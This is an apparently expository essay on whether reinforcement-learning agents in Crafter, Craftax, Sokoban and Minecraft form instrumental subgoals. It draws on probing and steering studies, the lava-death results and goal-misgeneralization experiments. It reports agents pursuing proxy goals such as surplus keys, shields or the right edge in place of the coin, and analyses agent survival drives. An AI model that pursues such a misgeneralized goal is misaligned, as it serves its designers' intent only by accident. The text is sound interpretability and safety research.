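Nearly all the failures of this prediction come from the comparison between weak and healthy agents, while the effect of hunger and thirst is almost universal. A cow raised the estimate for a weak, starving agent in 99.5% of states, and raised it more than for an equally weak but well-fed agent in 99.8%. The corresponding figures for water were 94.5% and 98.5%. The cow raised the estimate more for a weak, starving agent than for a healthy, starving one in only 83.5% of states, and the corresponding figure for water was 85.6%.

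Among the experiments on agents trained from scratch, this is the most direct evidence that agents learn to value food according to how much they need it.

Some of that value may still come from rewards for eating and for health. Because Naderi and colleagues used the first suitable moment in each episode, many of their states probably come just before the agent earned the achievement for its first cow or drink. That reward is the same for a full agent as for a hungry one, so it should mostly cancel out of the comparison, but it might not cancel completely. The observation doesn't list past achievements, so the critic has to infer from other clues whether the agent has already eaten its first cow. An empty food bar suggests that the agent hasn't eaten for a long time and perhaps never has, in which case the reward of 1 is still available. Repeating the test on later meals, with agents already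 carrying iron tools, would make this explanation much less likely.

The rewards for health could also produce the difference between weak and healthy agents. Suppose health changes by one point every 20 steps (an invented rate), falling without the cow and rising to a maximum of 9 with it. With the cow, a starving agent at health 2 avoids losing two points soon and regains seven over time, which is worth about 0.49 after discounting. A starving agent at health 9 with the cow avoids losing nine points over 180 steps, which is worth about 0.38. The health reward alone would therefore put the two cases in the predicted order, but with a gap of only about 0.1.

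Achievements would make a bigger gap. If rewards worth 3 still lie ahead when the agent would starve, losing them lowers the value by about 2.0 if it starves after 40 steps and about 0.5 if it starves after 180. The size of the gap could therefore show whether the agent values survival as a means to achievements or as a source of health points. The headline results can't show this because they measure only how often the order was right.

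The value estimate also depends on what is in view. Hafner notes that an agent in Crafter has to remember where the lakes are to survive for long. This agent has no memory, so a lake just outside its view can't raise the estimate, however thirsty the agent is.

### A pickaxe in front of a diamond

The diamond test used the step just before the agent collected its first diamond, when it was facing the diamond with an iron pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues removed the pickaxe, replaced every visible diamond with stone, or did both. They left out the 21 states in which the agent carried enough material to make another iron pickaxe, because it could still earn the diamond. The same filter removed 3,281 states from the iron test, a third of the total.

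A match in this test does not establish that the critic has learned how diamonds and iron pickaxes are connected. A critic that simply adds 0.5 for any visible diamond and 0.2 for any iron pickaxe would also score 100%, because it would always rank the version with both items highest. A test of the connection would need to check whether the pickaxe adds more to the value estimate when a diamond is in view than when none is. Naderi and colleagues have the four estimates needed for that comparison, but they report only which was highest.

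Their other results make it unlikely that the iron pickaxe adds a fixed bonus everywhere, because items in the inventory usually lower this critic's estimate. If the pickaxe lowers the estimate in most situations but raises it in front of a diamond, the estimate must depend on the combination of the two. That would be learned value for a tool. The direct reward for making an iron pickaxe can't explain it, because the agent had already received that reward. If anything, taking the pickaxe away should raise the estimate, because the reward would then seem to be still to come.

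The test covers only the easiest case, in which the tool is one action away from a reward of 1. Naderi and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover diamonds the agent still has to reach. The more interesting case for instrumental subgoals is an agent that has a pickaxe but hasn't yet found any ore.

The plant test had the highest score, but it gives little evidence that the agent values food as a means to other rewards. Eating the first ripe plant of an episode earns a reward of 1, and the agent was standing in front of the plant. Ripeness raised the value estimate by 0.65 on average, and that reward alone could account for the increase.

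The results support the claim that the critic has learned several conditions on which reward depends. Naderi and colleagues go further and conclude that it contains an implicit world model, meaning an internal representation of how the environment works. But a network can learn that a diamond plus an iron pickaxe means about one more point without being able to predict what the world will look like after the diamond is gone.

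### Why a fuller inventory lowers the estimate

This critic usually gives a lower value estimate when the agent is better equipped, although one might expect a higher estimate if resources are useful for almost any goal. Naderi and colleagues took one scene a fifth of the way through each episode and another four-fifths of the way through, and swapped the 12 inventory entries, which cover materials and tools, between them. In 89.1% of episodes, the later inventory lowered the estimate in both scenes. In one episode they plotted, the estimate started high, had fallen to nearly zero by about step 300, and rose briefly around step 610, when the agent found a diamond.

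The explanation is that each achievement pays only once. Suppose an agent is standing at a table with wood in hand, about to make its first wooden pickaxe, and that the rewards it can expect afterwards are worth 5. Before it makes the pickaxe, the correct estimate is

$$1 + 0.99 \times 5 = 5.95$$

and afterwards it is 5. The estimate falls by 0.95 at the very moment the agent acquires a tool it can't do without. Because the agent has no memory and no list of its achievements, the inventory is its best record of which rewards it has already collected, and a well-trained critic should use it in this way.

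The same reasoning explains a result that Naderi and colleagues describe as a limitation of their method. When stone is in view, having a wooden pickaxe typically lowers the value estimate, even though the agent can't collect stone without one. Without the pickaxe, the agent looks like a beginner that can still earn the reward for making one, and this can easily outweigh the tool's usefulness. Stone is also common, so having some in view adds little to the estimate. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the critic hasn't learned what a wooden pickaxe is for.

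With milestone rewards, the critic's estimates therefore don't show the full instrumental value of tools. If an agent were rewarded only for the diamond, its value estimate should rise at every step towards the diamond, as in the simplified chain from wood to diamond, and would reflect the pickaxe's full instrumental value.

The swaps also create situations that were probably rare or absent in the critic's training, such as an agent deep inside a mountain with no pickaxe. The critic's estimates for these situations are extrapolated from more common ones, so a single odd estimate from an edited state wouldn't mean much. The inventory result is probably reliable, though, because it holds in both directions and matches the decline during normal play.

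### Deaths in lava

The agent died by walking into lava in 69.0% of the test episodes. Naderi and colleagues explain that lava ends the episode with no negative reward, whereas an agent dying of hunger or in a fight receives a reward of -0.1 for every health point it loses. An agent that no longer expects to gain any reward can therefore get a higher total reward by entering the lava than by starving.

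*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) covers this case in theory, for an idealised agent that knows its environment and maximises expected reward. For such an agent, dying is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is always zero. Martin, Everitt and Hutter proved that if rewards are never negative and some action still leads to a positive return, the agent avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Whether the agent preserves itself therefore depends on whether it expects more reward from living than from dying. It doesn't need an explicit representation of death to behave this way.

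A Crafter agent can pass from one case to the other within a single episode. At the start it has up to 22 points ahead of it. Once it has unlocked everything, the only rewards left are those for health, and an agent at full health can't gain a point without losing one first. If it loses a point at step $D$ and regains it at a later step $U$, the two rewards together are worth

$$-0.1\,\gamma^{D-1} + 0.1\,\gamma^{U-1} < 0$$

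The sum is negative because the gain comes later, so discounting shrinks it more. A point lost on the next step and regained 25 steps after that adds about −0.022. A point the agent never regains lowers the sum further. Living on yields at most zero, and only if the agent is never hurt again, while lava guarantees zero. The difference is small, but any risk of injury gives lava the higher expected return.

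### Deliberate exits and careless ones

However, the agent had seldom unlocked every achievement. It ate a grown plant in only about a fifth of episodes, so at least 70% of the lava deaths happened before it had unlocked them all. Lava ended 78.0% of the episodes in which the agent had collected a diamond and 64.2% of those in which it hadn't. Episodes without a diamond were more common, so they account for about 60% of all the lava deaths.

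Discounting can explain some of this. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 229 steps away is worth 0.1 now, the same as one health point. Even a diamond that the agent was certain to reach in 300 steps would be worth only 0.05. An agent that is about to lose a health point and has no diamond in sight may therefore get a higher discounted return by dying than by continuing to search, although an observer who counts achievements would think it gave up too soon.

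Carelessness would also explain the deaths, since a policy that ignores lava late in an episode would produce many of the same deaths as one that seeks it. Hafner placed lava in the mountains, which also hold the caves and ores, so an agent looking for diamonds spends a lot of time near lava. If the rest of the episode is worth only a few hundredths of a point, falling in loses the agent only that much reward, and training would do little to make it careful.

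Naderi and colleagues favour the reading that the agent entered lava deliberately, citing data from the last state before each lava death. The critic's value estimate was negative in 71.8% of these states. At least one of food, drink and energy was at 2 or below in 99.2%, and health was full in 57.2%. They infer that the agent had recognised its health was about to decline.

The negative estimates are relevant evidence. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy steps into the lava next. Because that step returns zero, the correct value of the state is

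$$V = p \times 0 + (1-p)\,V_{\text{other}} = (1-p)\,V_{\text{other}}$$

where $V_{\text{other}}$ is the average return if the agent does something else. A negative value therefore means that the alternatives, as this policy would carry them out, are on average worse than lava. It doesn't rule out one good alternative that the policy seldom takes, such as walking to a nearby lake. Errors in the critic also matter, because the values in question are close to zero, and a critic that has to predict returns of several points early in an episode could easily get the sign wrong late in it. And in the other 28% of cases the estimate was zero or positive, so by the critic's own reckoning the agent gained nothing by dying, and often lost something.

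The low food, drink and energy levels are harder to assess without a comparison. If the agent usually lets one of the three run down late in an episode, 99.2% may be close to the rate for all late states. A useful comparison would be states in which the agent stood beside lava and turned away. Much higher levels in those states would favour the deliberate reading, as would recordings of the agent crossing safe ground to reach lava from a distance.

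### A penalty of 2 for dying

Naderi and colleagues trained a second agent for 10 billion steps with a penalty of 2 for any death, including death in lava. They report that it stopped ending its episodes this way and became significantly better at the two hardest achievements, collecting a diamond and eating a grown plant. The death penalty in CrafterDojo had a similar effect.

The penalty for dying is large compared with everything else the agent can gain or lose late in an episode. Dying now subtracts 2 from the return, while dying 100 steps from now subtracts only 0.73 after discounting, so surviving those 100 steps is worth 1.27. By comparison, the agent loses about 0.02 when its health dips and recovers.

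The first agent could therefore have learned to avoid lava, since the same kind of network did so once dying was penalised. This doesn't settle whether the first agent's deaths were deliberate, because a penalty discourages careless deaths as much as deliberate ones. The gain on diamonds and plants may also have come from the learning rate, which Naderi and colleagues lowered steadily to zero over each full run. The second agent had finished its run, but the first was taken a tenth of the way through its 100 billion steps, when its learning rate had barely begun to fall. Matthews and colleagues noticed that reward in the larger game, Craftax, climbed faster towards the end of training whether the run lasted 1 billion steps or 10 billion, and attributed this to the learning-rate schedule. Training an agent for 10 billion steps on the same schedule without the penalty would show how much the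 penalty contributed.

Naderi and colleagues call a state with a negative estimate "depressed", write that the agent took "the coward's way out", and compare it with successful people who fall into despair once they have everything they wanted. This is best read as metaphor, because the estimate is a forecast of points, and a forecast slightly below zero is no evidence of a mood. The word is also misleading under their own remedy, a penalty of 2 for dying. An agent that has unlocked everything can then only lose points, so a correct estimate would be negative for the rest of the episode. The agent would count as depressed throughout, yet it avoids the lava. Its behaviour depends on whether living on has a higher value than dying, and the penalty lowered the value of dying.

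### Survival as a means

On either reading, the lava deaths count against the idea that this agent valued survival for its own sake. It kept itself fed and alive for hundreds of steps while there were rewards to collect. Later, when staying alive was worth little or nothing, it either sought death or stopped trying to avoid it. An agent with a strong, persistent drive to survive would have kept away from lava to the end. This behaviour fits survival as an instrumental subgoal, but the evidence is imperfect because the small reward for health pushes the agent to protect itself early in an episode and later makes staying alive worse than dying in lava.

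The result is less informative about whether drives persist in general. The agent repeatedly reached the barren late stage of an episode during its 10 billion steps of training, so training could remove caution that no longer increased reward. A drive is more likely to persist in situations that training never covered, because nothing has corrected the old behaviour there.

Apart from the lava deaths, all of this evidence concerns the critic, which doesn't choose the agent's actions. A critic that valued cows according to hunger for billions of steps probably influenced the policy, and the agent did eat a cow in practically every episode. But it could have eaten those cows on sight, hungry or not. Researchers could test the policy with the same edits, deleting the cow or refilling the food bar to see whether the agent becomes less likely to step toward the cow's position. To learn whether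 the policy network also contains anything like "get that cow", they would have to examine its internal activity, for example with probes.

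## Whether the network holds subgoals inside

To find out whether an agent has a represented subgoal such as "get that cow", researchers examine the *activations* of the network that picks its actions. Activations are the values of the network's internal units as it processes a scene.

### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher suspects that a Crafter agent's activations contain its next objective, which may be a cow, water or a tree. The researcher lets the agent play, records the activations $g$ at each step, and afterwards labels each step with what the agent went on to get. A probe then learns a list of weights $w_k$ for each objective $k$ and uses it to compute a score:

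$$\ell_k = w_k \cdot g$$

The probe's prediction is the objective with the highest score. Training changes only the probe, not the agent's network. Researchers keep the probe this simple because a more powerful classifier could infer the objective from activations that only describe the scene.

Even a simple probe can predict what the agent will do next without detecting a subgoal. If the agent's food is at 2 and the only useful thing in view is a cow two cells away, anyone looking at the screen could guess that the agent will go for the cow. The network computes its activations from the screen, so they probably encode the food level and the cow's position whether or not the network has anything like a goal. Researchers therefore train a second probe, the baseline, on the raw observation. If the baseline predicts just as well, the original probe's success is no evidence of a subgoal.

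This comparison can suggest a subgoal that does not exist or miss one that does. A linear probe only adds up evidence, so the baseline cannot easily detect a combination such as "has wood and is standing at a table". The network may have computed that combination while choosing a move, and a probe on its activations would then outperform the baseline even if they contain no subgoal. Conversely, if hungry agents near cows always hunt, the baseline will predict the hunt perfectly, so the activation probe can at best tie with it, even if the network does hold the subgoal "get that cow".

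A better test is *steering*, in which the researcher changes the activations and watches what the agent does. The simplest way is to add the probe's own weights:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

This raises the score for objective $k$ by $\lVert w_k\rVert^2$. If $k$ is water and the probe has found the variable that the policy uses, the agent should turn away from the cow and head for the lake. (Unlike a counterfactual edit, steering leaves the scene alone and changes only what the network has made of it.)

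### Predicting the next achievement in Crafter

In an early attempt, *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*, Moon, Yeom and colleagues (2023) trained a PPO agent in Crafter for a million steps, then trained a probe to predict from its activations which of the 22 achievements would come next. The probe was right 44.9% of the time, but with low confidence, giving the correct achievement a median probability of 0.24.

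Guessing at random among 22 achievements would be right 4.5% of the time, but that is too low a baseline for judging the probe's 44.9% accuracy. Some achievements take far longer to reach than others and so account for far more of the recorded steps. A probe that always named the most common one would beat 4.5%, and Moon and colleagues don't report by how much. They also report no baseline trained on the raw image. They drew the probe's training and test data from one pool of 215,578 recorded steps and don't mention splitting it by episode, so nearly identical moments may have ended up in both.

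A bigger problem is that the labels came from recorded episodes of a separate expert agent, so the probe predicted what the expert did next, not what the PPO agent would have done. A high score would show that the PPO agent's activations contain enough information about a scene to predict what a good player does in it, but not that the PPO agent has that subgoal itself. The policy and the critic also share these activations, and the critic needs some information about which achievement is coming to estimate the return, so the probe could be detecting information that the policy never uses.

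Moon and colleagues took the low confidence as a sign that the agent needed help, and added a second training objective. Alongside PPO, they trained the network to give similar activations to a moment of play and to the achievement that followed it. The probe's accuracy rose to 73.6% and its median confidence to 0.752. The agent's Crafter score also rose, from 15.6 to 19.0 with this objective alone, and to 21.8 with two further additions, one of which gave the policy information about the last achievement it had unlocked.

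The improvement suggests that information about the next achievement is useful for playing Crafter, and that a million steps of training on reward alone had not made it easy to read from the network. The short horizon may be partly responsible. The discount factor was 0.95, which makes an achievement 50 steps away worth 0.08 of an immediate one, so the agent had little reason to keep track of one that far off. The 73.6% can't count as evidence of a subgoal acquired from reward, because the designers trained the network to contain the information the probe was used to detect.

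### Redirecting an agent in Craftax

A researcher working with Craftax in 2025 ran the missing controls on an agent with a thousand times as much practice. The agent was a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with about 5 million weights. It trained with PPO for a billion steps and could look back at its past observations, so it had the means to carry a subgoal from step to step. The researcher trained probes to predict four things about the agent's own future:

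- the next achievement it would unlock;
- the next item it would gather;
- the next item it would craft;
- the next square in view that it would interact with.

The probes were accurate, but so were baselines that saw only the raw observation. In Craftax, the inventory and surroundings usually make the next step obvious. Attempts to steer the agent by adding the probes' weights to its activations did not change what it pursued.

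The researcher then tried changing the network's weights instead of its activations. The researcher trained a copy of the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, such as one given only for killing cows, and heavily penalized changes to its weights. After ranking the weights by how much they had changed, the researcher transplanted only the most-changed ones into the original agent and measured how well it did under the new reward.

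The twelve rewards were for hunting each of four creatures, making torches or arrows, gathering each of four materials, and placing stone on water or on lava. Transplanting 500 to 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the network, was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy. Repeating the retraining in different worlds changed many of the same weights. The weights changed by rewards for similar skills, such as hunting zombies and hunting skeletons, also overlapped a good deal. When the researcher transplanted the weights for two rewards together, the agent mostly pursued both.

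The researcher concluded that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals and no general planner that one could give a new goal. On this reading, the sight of coal sets off habits useful for getting coal, and the transplant strengthens those habits. The researcher rightly called the evidence on what the weights do inconclusive. All the transplanted values came from new training on the new reward, so the experiment measures how little has to change to redirect the agent and doesn't show that the original agent already contained a "hunt cows" goal. The penalty on changing weights also made a small set of changes likely from the outset.

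It would count against the reflex reading if the agent with the torch weights, seeing coal only across water, first dug stone, then bridged the water and took the coal. A habit triggered by coal would send the agent straight to the shore, so explaining the digging would require further habits. It would also count against reflexes if adjusting a single small set of weights could give the agent any of the twelve goals, or a goal that had never earned reward in the original training. The probes could be more informative if the researcher tested them only where the screen leaves the next move open, for example when the agent has a cow on one side, a tree on the other and a use for both.

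### A plan that researchers could read and rewrite

The best evidence that reward alone can produce an internal plan comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The agents in these studies earned 1 for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and lost 0.1 per step. The pushes before a box reaches its target earn nothing, so they are useful only as a means of getting it there.

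In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that carries its activations from one step to the next and has a separate set of activations for each square of the board. It has no world model like DreamerV3's. They set three conditions for planning: the agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

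For each square, their probes predicted whether a box would ever leave it and, if so, in which direction. Each probe's only input was the 32 activations for that square, and its 160 weights were too few for it to solve the puzzle on its own. The probes did far better than baselines trained on the raw board. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes also improved when the agent had to stand still for five steps. The board did not change during those steps, so information copied from it would have stayed the same.

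To test whether the agent acts on these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "no box will leave here" along the short route, and those for the required direction at the start of the long one. When they changed the last layer, the agent pushed the box the long way and solved the level in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% for random changes of the same size. For the agent's own walking route, the figures were 98.8% and 27.8%. In the first layer, the probe's weights redirected the box in 56.2% of cases, but random changes did so in 31.5%, so the success rate would have meant little without this control.

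Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a similar test on hard levels from the standard collection. They made the smallest change to the activations that brings the probe's score up to a chosen level $\alpha$:

$$g' = g + \frac{w_k}{\lVert w_k\rVert^2}\,\max\big(0,\ \alpha - w_k\cdot g\big)$$

The table compares how well four probes predicted the agent's future with how often the researchers could use them to change it. The prediction score is F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. The last column counts a success if the researchers could bring about any one of the alternatives, since some would obviously have ruined the level.

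| What the probe predicts | Prediction (F1) | Steering works, on average | Steering works, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave each square | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will leave each square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicts fairly well which box the Sokoban network will push, but steering with it barely changes what the network does. A researcher who had tried only the last two probes might have wrongly concluded that the network holds no plan. Probing the Craftax agent for the next item is the same kind of test, so the failure to steer that agent is weaker evidence against represented subgoals than it first appears. Its network may store subgoals in a form that nobody has probed for, perhaps as a path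 across the map.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went on to find the plan without probes. The network has 96 *channels*, each holding one number for every square. In 59 of them, called path channels, a high number on a square means roughly "push the box right from here" or "walk up from here". When the researchers erased what these channels carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't only due to there being more path channels. Writing directly into the channels for the agent's path redirected the agent 53.2% of the time, against 20.7% for the earlier probe. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes gave some weight to channels that only correlate with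 the plan.

The 2025 study also explains how the network builds a route:

1. Boxes and targets produce activity on the squares next to them.
2. The network's weights extend this activity one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target.
3. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
4. If two directions compete on the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

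To check this account, the researchers multiplied the weights responsible for extending paths by 1.4. The network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, then solved a 40-by-40 board. They found the same main mechanisms in four other networks trained from different starting points. In 2024 they had concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't compare several plans, but the competition in the last step looks like a simple version of such a comparison.

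Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as a confirmed mesa-optimizer, which is reasonable if the term requires only an internal search for ways to reach an objective. Its objective differs from the reward in one small respect, since path strength ignores the cost per step and the agent selects short routes only because they connect sooner. But the network plans to put boxes on targets, which is what training rewarded, so the result gives no reason to think it would pursue anything else.

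Early in a level, the same agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowers its reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues showed in 2024 that circling gives the agent more time to compute. The plan decoded by the probe improves by 0.96 points per step during these circles, compared with 0.60 at comparable moments outside them. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles. Circling is thus an instrumental behaviour that was not itself rewarded. It need not involve a represented subgoal of its own, since a habit of circling while the plan is unsettled would be enough to produce it.

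Sokoban favours planning more than Crafter does, because the whole board is in view, nothing moves by chance, and mistakes are often permanent. The Sokoban network also has a part of its internal state for each square and runs several rounds of computation before each move. In Crafter, an agent can collect a lot of reward by reacting sensibly to what it sees. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent in a generic environment would learn to plan.

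### Agents that return to remembered food

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, changed Craftax to make memory more valuable. In their version, ForageWorld, cows appear at fixed places on a 96 by 96 map and run out when the agent eats them, while predators hunt near the food. The agent sees only the 9 by 11 cells around it. At each step it receives a reward of 0.1, plus 0.1 for each of health, food, drink and energy that is above 5, and loses 0.1 for each that is below 5. An agent with all four above 5 receives 0.5 per step.

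Because the reward counts the food level itself, eating is too close to the final goal to be a good test of an instrumental subgoal. Exploring, remembering where cows live and making tools are better ones, since none of them earns anything. The behavioural evidence on these is encouraging. Trained agents first explored a new map in widening loops and then returned to places where they had found food, often by direct routes. Roughly 20,000 rounds into training, they abruptly began to travel further and to craft tools much more often. (ForageWorld's predators may make tools more worthwhile than they were for Ji and colleagues' survival-only agents.)

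Simmons-Edler and colleagues also analysed which feeding places the agents returned to. The agents preferred places where they had seen more cows, met fewer predators and eaten less often. This suggests that they took several factors into account, including some that were no longer visible. But the analysis assumes that an agent chose each place 50 steps before eating there, so an agent that came across a good place by chance would also appear to have chosen it. The evidence that memory matters is firmer, because agents without memory did much worse.

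The neural evidence concerns the agent's location. From the 512 activations that the network carries from step to step, a simple linear model could estimate the agent's past or future position, up to 50 to 100 steps away, better than a guess based on how far agents typically move. Simmons-Edler and colleagues take this as a sign of planning, but a network that only tracked its current position would also allow predictions better than chance, because an agent's present position helps predict its future one. For example, an agent at the eastern edge of the map can only go west or stay near the edge. A fairer baseline would predict the agent's future position from its true current position and recent direction. The researchers also don't report any steering experiments, such as overwriting the remembered position to see whether the agent sets off for the wrong place.

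Besides using PPO, the researchers trained the network to output the agent's position, and the position signal depended on this extra objective. Without it, the linear model could no longer beat the simple guess, and the agents did worse on large maps, though not on small ones. As with Moon and colleagues' 73.6%, the clearest signal inside the network came from an objective that the designers had added rather than from reward. The trips back to food are still good evidence of instrumental behaviour, and they suggest that the agent keeps something like a destination in memory, but nobody has yet found that destination in its activations.

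### The villager under the leaves

Behaviour that looks purposeful can still mislead. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied the version of VPT that was trained with reinforcement learning to make diamond pickaxes. They placed a villager in brown clothes under tree leaves and held him there with invisible blocks. In roughly 30% of episodes, the agent punched him to death, which takes about 20 blows.

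Jucys and colleagues think that the agent attacked the villager because it mistook him for a tree trunk. Someone who saw only the attack might conclude that the agent is aggressive or has learned to kill villagers for some benefit. In one recorded episode, it punched the villager for a few seconds, then looked up and chopped the logs above him. When villagers were free to move, it sometimes attacked those standing under leaves but stopped when they ran off.

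Jucys and colleagues class the killing as goal misgeneralization, but the agent could have mistaken its target for a tree trunk and still been after wood, just as in training. It may also have had no goal at that moment, only a habit of hitting brown things under leaves. The video is consistent with all three explanations. Changing the clothes and the leaves one at a time would show what triggers the attack, and steering might show whether "get wood" is active inside the network while it happens.

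Their other trials show how little a single episode proves. They gave the agent an iron pickaxe and put it in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore, which was worth about 20 times as much reward. It went for the tree the first time and the ore the second. Two episodes with one choice each are compatible with almost any underlying probability of choosing the tree, from about 1% to 99%. In another trial, they gave the agent enough logs at the start to make a crafting table. In most episodes, it used the logs and carried on. But on the very first try, it opened its inventory, picked up the logs, dropped them and went looking for trees. That episode alone would suggest a fixed drive to chop wood whether or not the agent needs it, but the researchers had to run more than 500 further episodes to see the behaviour again.

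The agent's memory also limits what kind of subgoal it can hold. Making a diamond pickaxe takes 3 to 10 minutes, but the agent's network can look back only 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. Older observations can leave traces, but in one test these shifted its action probabilities by only about 0.1%. The agent still needs its short memory. When the researchers wiped it at every step, the agent barely managed to chop one log and never crafted anything. So the network probably can't store an aim such as "get iron" for the minutes it takes to carry out. Either the agent works out the aim again every few seconds from its tools and surroundings, or it has no such aim and each result triggers the next habit.

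## How a means can become an end

Training corrects an agent only in the situations that come up during training. Suppose a Minecraft agent earns reward only for diamonds and trains where food is so scarce that it is always hungry by the time it finds a cow. It could learn to hunt because eating makes it more likely to get a diamond, in which case it would ignore cows when full. Or it could learn to value beef in itself and collect it whenever possible. Both policies lead to the same behaviour and reward during training, so the reward can't favour either one. They would differ only in new conditions, such as Peaceful difficulty, where the agent doesn't get hungry but the second policy would still make it stop for cows.

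The policy that training produces depends on chance, such as the network's random starting weights, and on which rules the network learns most easily. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) expect agents to pick up a substitute for the rewarded goal when the substitute is simpler to recognise or turns up more often. Beef meets both conditions, since a cow is easy to see and an agent may meet a dozen of them for every diamond.

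Exact ties like this are probably rare, since a few training episodes will usually expose the difference. But a few may not be enough, as Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved. Call an episode *distinguishing* if an agent that pursues the substitute goal can lose reward by doing so, and let $\alpha$ be the share of training episodes that are distinguishing. Scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the substitute everywhere loses nothing in ordinary episodes and at most 1 in each distinguishing one, so its average shortfall is

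$$V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{substitute}} \;\le\; (1-\alpha)\times 0 + \alpha \times 1 = \alpha$$

Real training stops a little short of the best possible policy. If it can stop at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, then it can stop at the policy with the substitute goal.

In practice the shortfall can be far below this limit. Suppose one training episode in a hundred takes place on Peaceful, and the agent wastes 20 steps there on a cow. With a discount factor of 0.99, the detour costs it 18% of the diamond's value in that episode, but only 0.18% on average over training. Luck in where the diamonds lie would easily hide a difference of that size. (The theorem shows that such a policy can survive training. It doesn't say how likely training is to find it.)

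Researchers call the result *goal misgeneralization*, in which the agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the rewarded one only during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it by behaviour alone, without requiring the network to represent the goal internally.

### Surplus keys and useless shields

In 2019 Matthew Barnett suggested a game, keys and chests, in which an agent might come to pursue a means as an end. The agent moves through a maze, collecting keys and opening chests. Only opening a chest earns reward, and each chest uses up one key. Langosco and colleagues built the game and trained agents on it with PPO for 200 million steps. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so every key could be used and an agent had little reason not to collect them all.

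The next test put the agents in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agents took detours to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen.

Apart from that trap, the mistake did fairly little harm. These agents trained with a discount factor of 0.999, so a 50-step detour for a useless key lowers the value of the remaining chest by only 5%. It's hard to say how strongly the keys attracted the agents, because Langosco and colleagues describe the behaviour without counting the surplus keys. They report much lower returns in the test mazes than in training, but the two kinds of maze may also have differed in how many chests an agent could open.

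Shah and colleagues measured a similar effect more carefully in a game called Monster Gridworld. On a 14 by 14 grid, the agent earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 each time a monster catches it. The grid starts with five apples, five monsters and five shields. Picking up a shield earns nothing, but if a monster runs into an agent carrying one, both the monster and the shield disappear. The monsters chase the agent and sometimes move twice in a turn, so the agent can't simply outrun them. The best plan is to concentrate on shields while monsters remain and on apples after that.

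Researchers trained three groups of ten agents, one on episodes of 25 steps, one on 100 and one on 200. The 25-step episodes nearly always ended with monsters still on the grid. Each agent trained for at least 3 billion steps. The researchers then discarded the best and worst agents in each group and tested the other eight on episodes of 200 steps. All the groups usually destroyed the monsters. Once the monsters were gone, the agents trained on 100 or 200 steps picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random. Those trained on 25 steps kept seeking out shields and collected fewer apples as a result.

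The failure was partial, since the short-episode agents still ate apples and their behaviour fell between treating shields as a means and always preferring them. Lack of practice was not the cause, because performance had levelled off by the end of training. These agents lacked experience of a grid without monsters, which episodes of 100 steps provided. Similarly, the unrewarding end of an episode may have kept survival from becoming a goal in itself for the Craftax-Classic agent that died in lava.

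Neither experiment quite proves that a means had become an end. An agent that had rarely seen the last monster die had no way of learning that monsters don't come back. If it had anything like expectations, it might have collected shields against the next attack, so the shields would still have been a means and the agent would simply have been wrong about the world. Likewise, an agent that had always found a chest left over might collect keys as if more chests would turn up. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in these tests. Giving the agents experience of empty grids while the reward for apples was switched off would distinguish them. An agent that mistakenly expected more monsters could then learn to stop collecting shields, but one that valued shields for their own sake would have no reason to stop.

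The critic's estimates don't settle the matter either, because the critic and the policy can learn different substitutes for the goal. Langosco and colleagues found this in CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps from left to right to reach a coin. In training, the coin always lay against a wall at the far right. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. The critic gave high estimates at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin there hardly changed them. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, yet all 114 times the agent got there, it ran through and kept going. The critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, while the policy had learned to go right. So even if a critic's estimates for cows depend strictly on hunger, as they mostly did in Craftax-Classic, the policy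 may still pursue cows when the agent is full.

### How many exceptions training needs

Later experiments reproduced these failures and measured how much variety in training was needed to prevent them. Shah and colleagues repeated CoinRun with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and again got agents that ran to the end of the level. When they let the coin appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, the agents learned to find it wherever it was. In Langosco and colleagues' version, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels led to a large improvement.

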